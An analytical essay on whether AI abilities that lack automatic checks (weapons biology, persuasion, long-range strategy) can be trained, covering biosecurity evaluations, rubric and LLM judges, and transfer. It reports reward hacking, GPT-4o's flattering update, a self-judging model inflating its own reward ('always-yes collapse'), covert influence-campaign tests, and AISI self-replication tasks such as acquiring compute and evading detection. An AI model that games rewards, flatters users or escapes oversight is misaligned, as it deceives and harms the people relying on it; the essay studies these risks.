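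OpenAI's models seem to have a similar gap. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a trial in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra and concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where experts scored 21.6%. It scored only three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test and did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests.

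Hacking and mathematics advanced much faster in the same months. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking, while Notebookcheck reports that the model stayed at the lower High level for biology and chemistry. This roughly fits the idea that abilities grow fastest where a program can check the work.

There are other explanations. Companies have little reason to train models to invent weapons and good reason to avoid it. A model can also improve a fair amount without moving up a step on a five-step scale. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

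### What a program can check in biology

A program can score a prediction if a laboratory has already measured the answer. Anthropic uses one such test, in which a model must predict how RNA sequences will behave and design better ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading human experts on it. OpenAI has a comparable test in which a model develops a new prediction method. A program measures the method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen, and OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately.

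The limit here is the scarcity of fresh measurements. In another OpenAI test, a model has to estimate whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. To be sure that no model had read the answers, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model's true accuracy were 70%, its score on 21 yes-or-no questions would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. So 21 results are enough only for a rough test, and far too few to train on.

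A poor automatic check may be worse than none. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire the test because its scoring can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not. Training a model on those scores would encourage reward hacking.

AISI's approach is a more promising grading method. Two language models score each set of laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. AISI then checked the scores by having some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory. LM2LM similarly used a few hundred real experiments to correct a predictor that needs little compute. Real experiments in biology take longer and need skilled people, so a developer could make fewer corrections.

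Simulated laboratories would remove the delay. Sequitur Research used one to test GPT-6.2 Astra on a project with harmless organisms that would have taken several weeks of real work. A simulation can teach a model to plan, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. But it can only return results that its designers already knew how to calculate, so it is least useful for the new discoveries that CB-2 is about.

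Experts can disagree about how much a model helps. Of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it depends heavily on slow, subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts. The review also suspects that Anthropic gave the model too little computing power on the RNA test, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Outsiders therefore can't be very sure that the apparent lack of progress in biology is real.

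### Persuasion

Persuasion has a verifier of sorts, since a survey can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but the measurement is noisy. Suppose one argument moves people 2 points further than another on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer would need to survey about 800 people for each argument before the difference reached twice its standard error.

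Training can still work under these conditions, since errors average out over many conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Some of the training used a reward model, which learned to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion, to pick the best one. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than the study found from using bigger models or tailoring arguments to the individual. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

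That result weakens the idea that persuasion is safe from this kind of training. A company can easily afford to collect the opinions of tens of thousands of people, and doing so requires no new books or web pages. However, the conversations were short, and the volunteers knew they were in a study. A propagandist would want lasting changes that affect how people vote or spend, and those take far longer to measure.

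Companies with many users already collect reactions without running surveys. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which edits people will accept. This works because the goal is the same for every user. A company could in principle learn in the same way from whether people buy a product or agree with a claim.

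In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Such ratings are easy to collect and flattery improves them, so training on them can teach a model to manipulate people even if nobody intends it.

Simulated people cost even less, and a developer can reset them. Anthropic tests whether a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets aren't human. A model trained against these targets for long enough might mainly learn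 the quirks of the program that simulates them.

### Politics, business and other long games

Strategy over months or years is the hardest of these abilities to practise. Patel asks what practice environment could teach an AI Lyndon Johnson's political skill, or Elon Musk's ability to build up a rocket company. Both abilities fail his test of "grindability", because nobody can replay Johnson's winning 1948 Senate race in Texas or the building of Musk's company.

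Real elections are also rare. Americans elect about 35 senators every two years. If a model ran a campaign in every Senate race, it would need about 300,000 years to collect as many results as the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Voters and opponents would change in the meantime, so what the model learned from earlier races would gradually become wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers have long considered learning in an environment that changes and can't be reset an open problem.

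Past records help a little in some fields. For instance, a developer can replay old share prices and score a model's trades, but the recorded prices don't react to those trades, and the model may have already read what happened next.

Patel thinks the way forward is for models to learn from the work people already give them. One method he discusses is on-policy self-distillation, which compares two copies of a model, one that can see the record of a long piece of work and one that can't. Training pushes the second copy to match the first copy's probabilities for each next token, until it behaves as though it remembered the work. This doesn't require checking whether the work succeeded in the end, and it corrects the model at every token.

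The method works only if the first copy drew the right lesson. A campaign team can win and still be wrong about why, and a model that saw only one campaign could make the same mistake and retain it permanently.

Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build its own simulation of a situation and rehearse in it. He points to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practiced for the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But Atari games have simple, fixed rules, and a simulation of the Senate would be only as good as the model's understanding of senators.

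### Does practice in mathematics and code help elsewhere?

Abilities without a verifier could also improve through transfer from subjects that have one. The clearest published evidence on this is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025), which tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects.

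These models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone using different methods. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model also did well in other subjects. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general abilities. This result is fairly encouraging for the laboratories' plan to expand reinforcement learning.

Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing abilities less. Patel describes it as changing a model only as much as the task requires. Good scores across many subjects can reflect either old abilities the model kept or new ones it gained.

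Dash and colleagues found some transfer in the opposite direction. They trained a small model only to follow instructions, such as requests for a certain length or format, and then tested it on mathematics.

| Reward used in training | Following instructions | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Checklist marked by a large language model | 85.0% | 90.2% | 40.0% | 28.5% |
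| Exact rules | 88.9% | 87.8% | 36.8% | 28.0% |

The exact rules gave the best results on the trained task but the smallest gains in mathematics. This isn't enough to establish that looser rewards teach broader habits, because each AIME has only 30 problems and the largest gain amounts to about 1.3 problems.

All of these tests have known answers, so transfer from algebra to a science exam doesn't tell us much about transfer to laboratory judgement or politics. Toner points out that even successful products can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, may owe its skill to habits learned in mathematics and code, or OpenAI may have found a way to grade web research directly.

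The biology assessments may be the better guide for dangerous abilities. Experts criticised the judgement and originality of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and experts testing other models made similar criticisms in September and November, after very large gains in mathematics and hacking. If general problem-solving skill transferred easily to inventing biological threats, those complaints would probably have faded. Their persistence is evidence against strong transfer but doesn't rule it out, because there were few testers and Anthropic notes that removing a model's refusals may have worsened some of the weaknesses.

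### From short tasks to long ones

Whether skills transfer to longer tasks matters as much as whether they transfer to other subjects. Nearly all training tasks end within hours or days, whereas many routes to catastrophe would take months. Patel doubts that skills learned on short tasks will carry over to such long ones. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they handle much longer stretches of text than they saw in training. Patel asks how office tasks would prepare a model to build a business from nothing if short practice doesn't even prepare it for longer text.

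He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Handling long text depends partly on memory, which engineers can improve separately from planning. Models have also kept getting better at finishing long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network lasted 15 hours. OpenAI hasn't published how long the model's training tasks were, though, so some of this ability may come from direct practice on tasks of similar length.

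Also, a model that can do each part of a task can't necessarily do the whole task. AISI has divided the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet into short tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, getting money and computers, and weakest at keeping their access. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, and that in a real attempt a model would have to combine them while avoiding detection.

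### Letting a model do the marking

Developers can also replace the missing verifier with a language model that judges the work. The simplest judge reads an answer and gives one overall verdict. A more reliable approach uses a rubric, a list of separate requirements that the judge checks one at a time. The reward is the share of requirements that the answer meets:

reward = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

Here K is the number of requirements, and vₖ is 1 if the judge marks the answer as meeting requirement k and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method "rubrics as rewards".

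Dash and colleagues measured why it helps. They used instructions that exact rules could also check, so they knew which verdicts were right. When their smaller judge gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 48% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones. The difference between those shares, which is Rad and colleagues' index J, was only 0.14. When the same judge checked one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of met requirements and 28% of unmet ones, for a J of 0.59.

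Averaging over several requirements also reduces noise in the reward. If the judge's errors on K requirements are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), so its standard deviation is at most 0.5 with one requirement and about 0.17 with nine. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a judge that misunderstands an answer will often get several requirements wrong together.

Training with this kind of reward raised the model's instruction-following score from 73.9% to 85.0%, about three-quarters of the improvement that exact rules achieved. The score depended on the quality of both the list and the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the model reached 75.1% with lists it had written itself before training, and 82.4% with lists from DeepSeek-R1.

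*LLM-as-a-Verifier* improves the judge in a different way. An ordinary judge picks the score it finds most likely and discards its doubts. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 5 out of 5 and a 40% chance of deserving 4, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. It will award both a 5. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average instead, which is 4.6 for the first answer and 4.9 for the second. Their full score also averages over several criteria and repeated readings:

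R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

C is the number of criteria and K is now the number of readings. The judge assigns probability p(v_g) to each possible score v_g, and φ(v_g) is that score's numerical value.

In one example, the judge made 100 comparisons between a good and a bad attempt to speed up a database query. With the ordinary method, it preferred the good attempt 12 times and declared a tie the other 88 times. Averaging on a 20-point scale removed the ties, and the judge then preferred the good attempt 77 times and the bad one 23 times. Tossing a coin to break the original ties would have given about 56 correct choices, so the improvement is smaller than the jump from 12 to 77 suggests.

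The method can pick the best of several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line tasks, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge choosing from the same attempts would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On simulated medical tasks, it raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as a reward in training. A simulated robot reached the same success rate with about 1.8 times fewer steps, and a language model learned mathematics about 1.1 times faster. In mathematics, the judge helped when every attempt in a group had failed, because it could still rank the reasoning. But both experiments added the judge's score to a reward for real success, so they show that a judge can speed up training that already has a verifier, which is easier than training without one.

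### How learned judges fail

Repeated readings remove a judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, going from 1 reading to 16 raised the judge's accuracy on pairs of attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank as the number of readings grew, because the readings shared the same bias on hard examples.

A shared bias does limited damage when the judge only picks among five finished attempts. It does more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. This happened in LM2LM when the predictor got no fresh experiments.

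The failure is quickest when a model marks its own work. A company might want this because it saves the cost of a separate judge, and because there may be no better model to judge its best one. Dash and colleagues tested the simplest set-up, in which every update changed both the writer and the judge. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and it became more lenient. Its real score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward it gave itself went up. They call this "always-yes collapse".

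Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, trains the model on examples whose correct verdicts are known and on its own recent work, and penalises it for approving parts of answers that failed overall. With eight votes on each requirement, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points. Longer training with a strong outside judge produced a gain of about eleven.

The difficulty is getting known verdicts. Exact rules can supply as many as a developer wants for instructions about length and format, but verdicts on new weapons would have to come from a laboratory. The experts' complaints also suggest that current models would be poor judges of weapons plans, since they are bad at telling feasible plans from implausible ones. Persuasion is easier to train this way, because a company can cheaply collect human reactions and train a judge to predict them. In strategy, a language model can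 judge whether a plan looks sensible, but that plan may still lose to an opponent who has read it.

### Tasks that only look uncheckable

Some of these tasks may look uncheckable only because models are still bad at them. A researcher tested this by giving the same task to 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three times each. The models had to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. One program argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which decides after seeing only six.

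The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded only as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before most attempts succeeded. GPT-3's code was close to nonsense. Later models left the hardest parts blank, and o3 made mistakes as small as a missing minus sign, which made the program treat the two opponents as partners.

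The researcher also claims that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with a verifier, because all the attempts were so poor that no check could have ranked them. Once models started to produce partly working versions, the same 14 requirements separated them easily. The 2023 situation is an example of the problem of groups in which every attempt scores 0. If the claim is right, some fields would become trainable as general ability rises, without anyone inventing a new verifier.

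One task can show that this happens but not how often, and this task was a favourable choice. The answer was a computer program that people had already built and described, so the researcher could write the list of requirements with a correct version in mind. The models may also have been trained on the original paper. A fairer test would set the lists in advance for many tasks, including some that models still fail, and check whether rising partial scores predict later success.

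Laboratory planning might pass such a test in part, because experts can often say which steps a plan is missing. But they have no finished example from which to write a list of requirements for an unbuilt weapon or an undecided election. A campaign could also meet every requirement on such a list and still lose.
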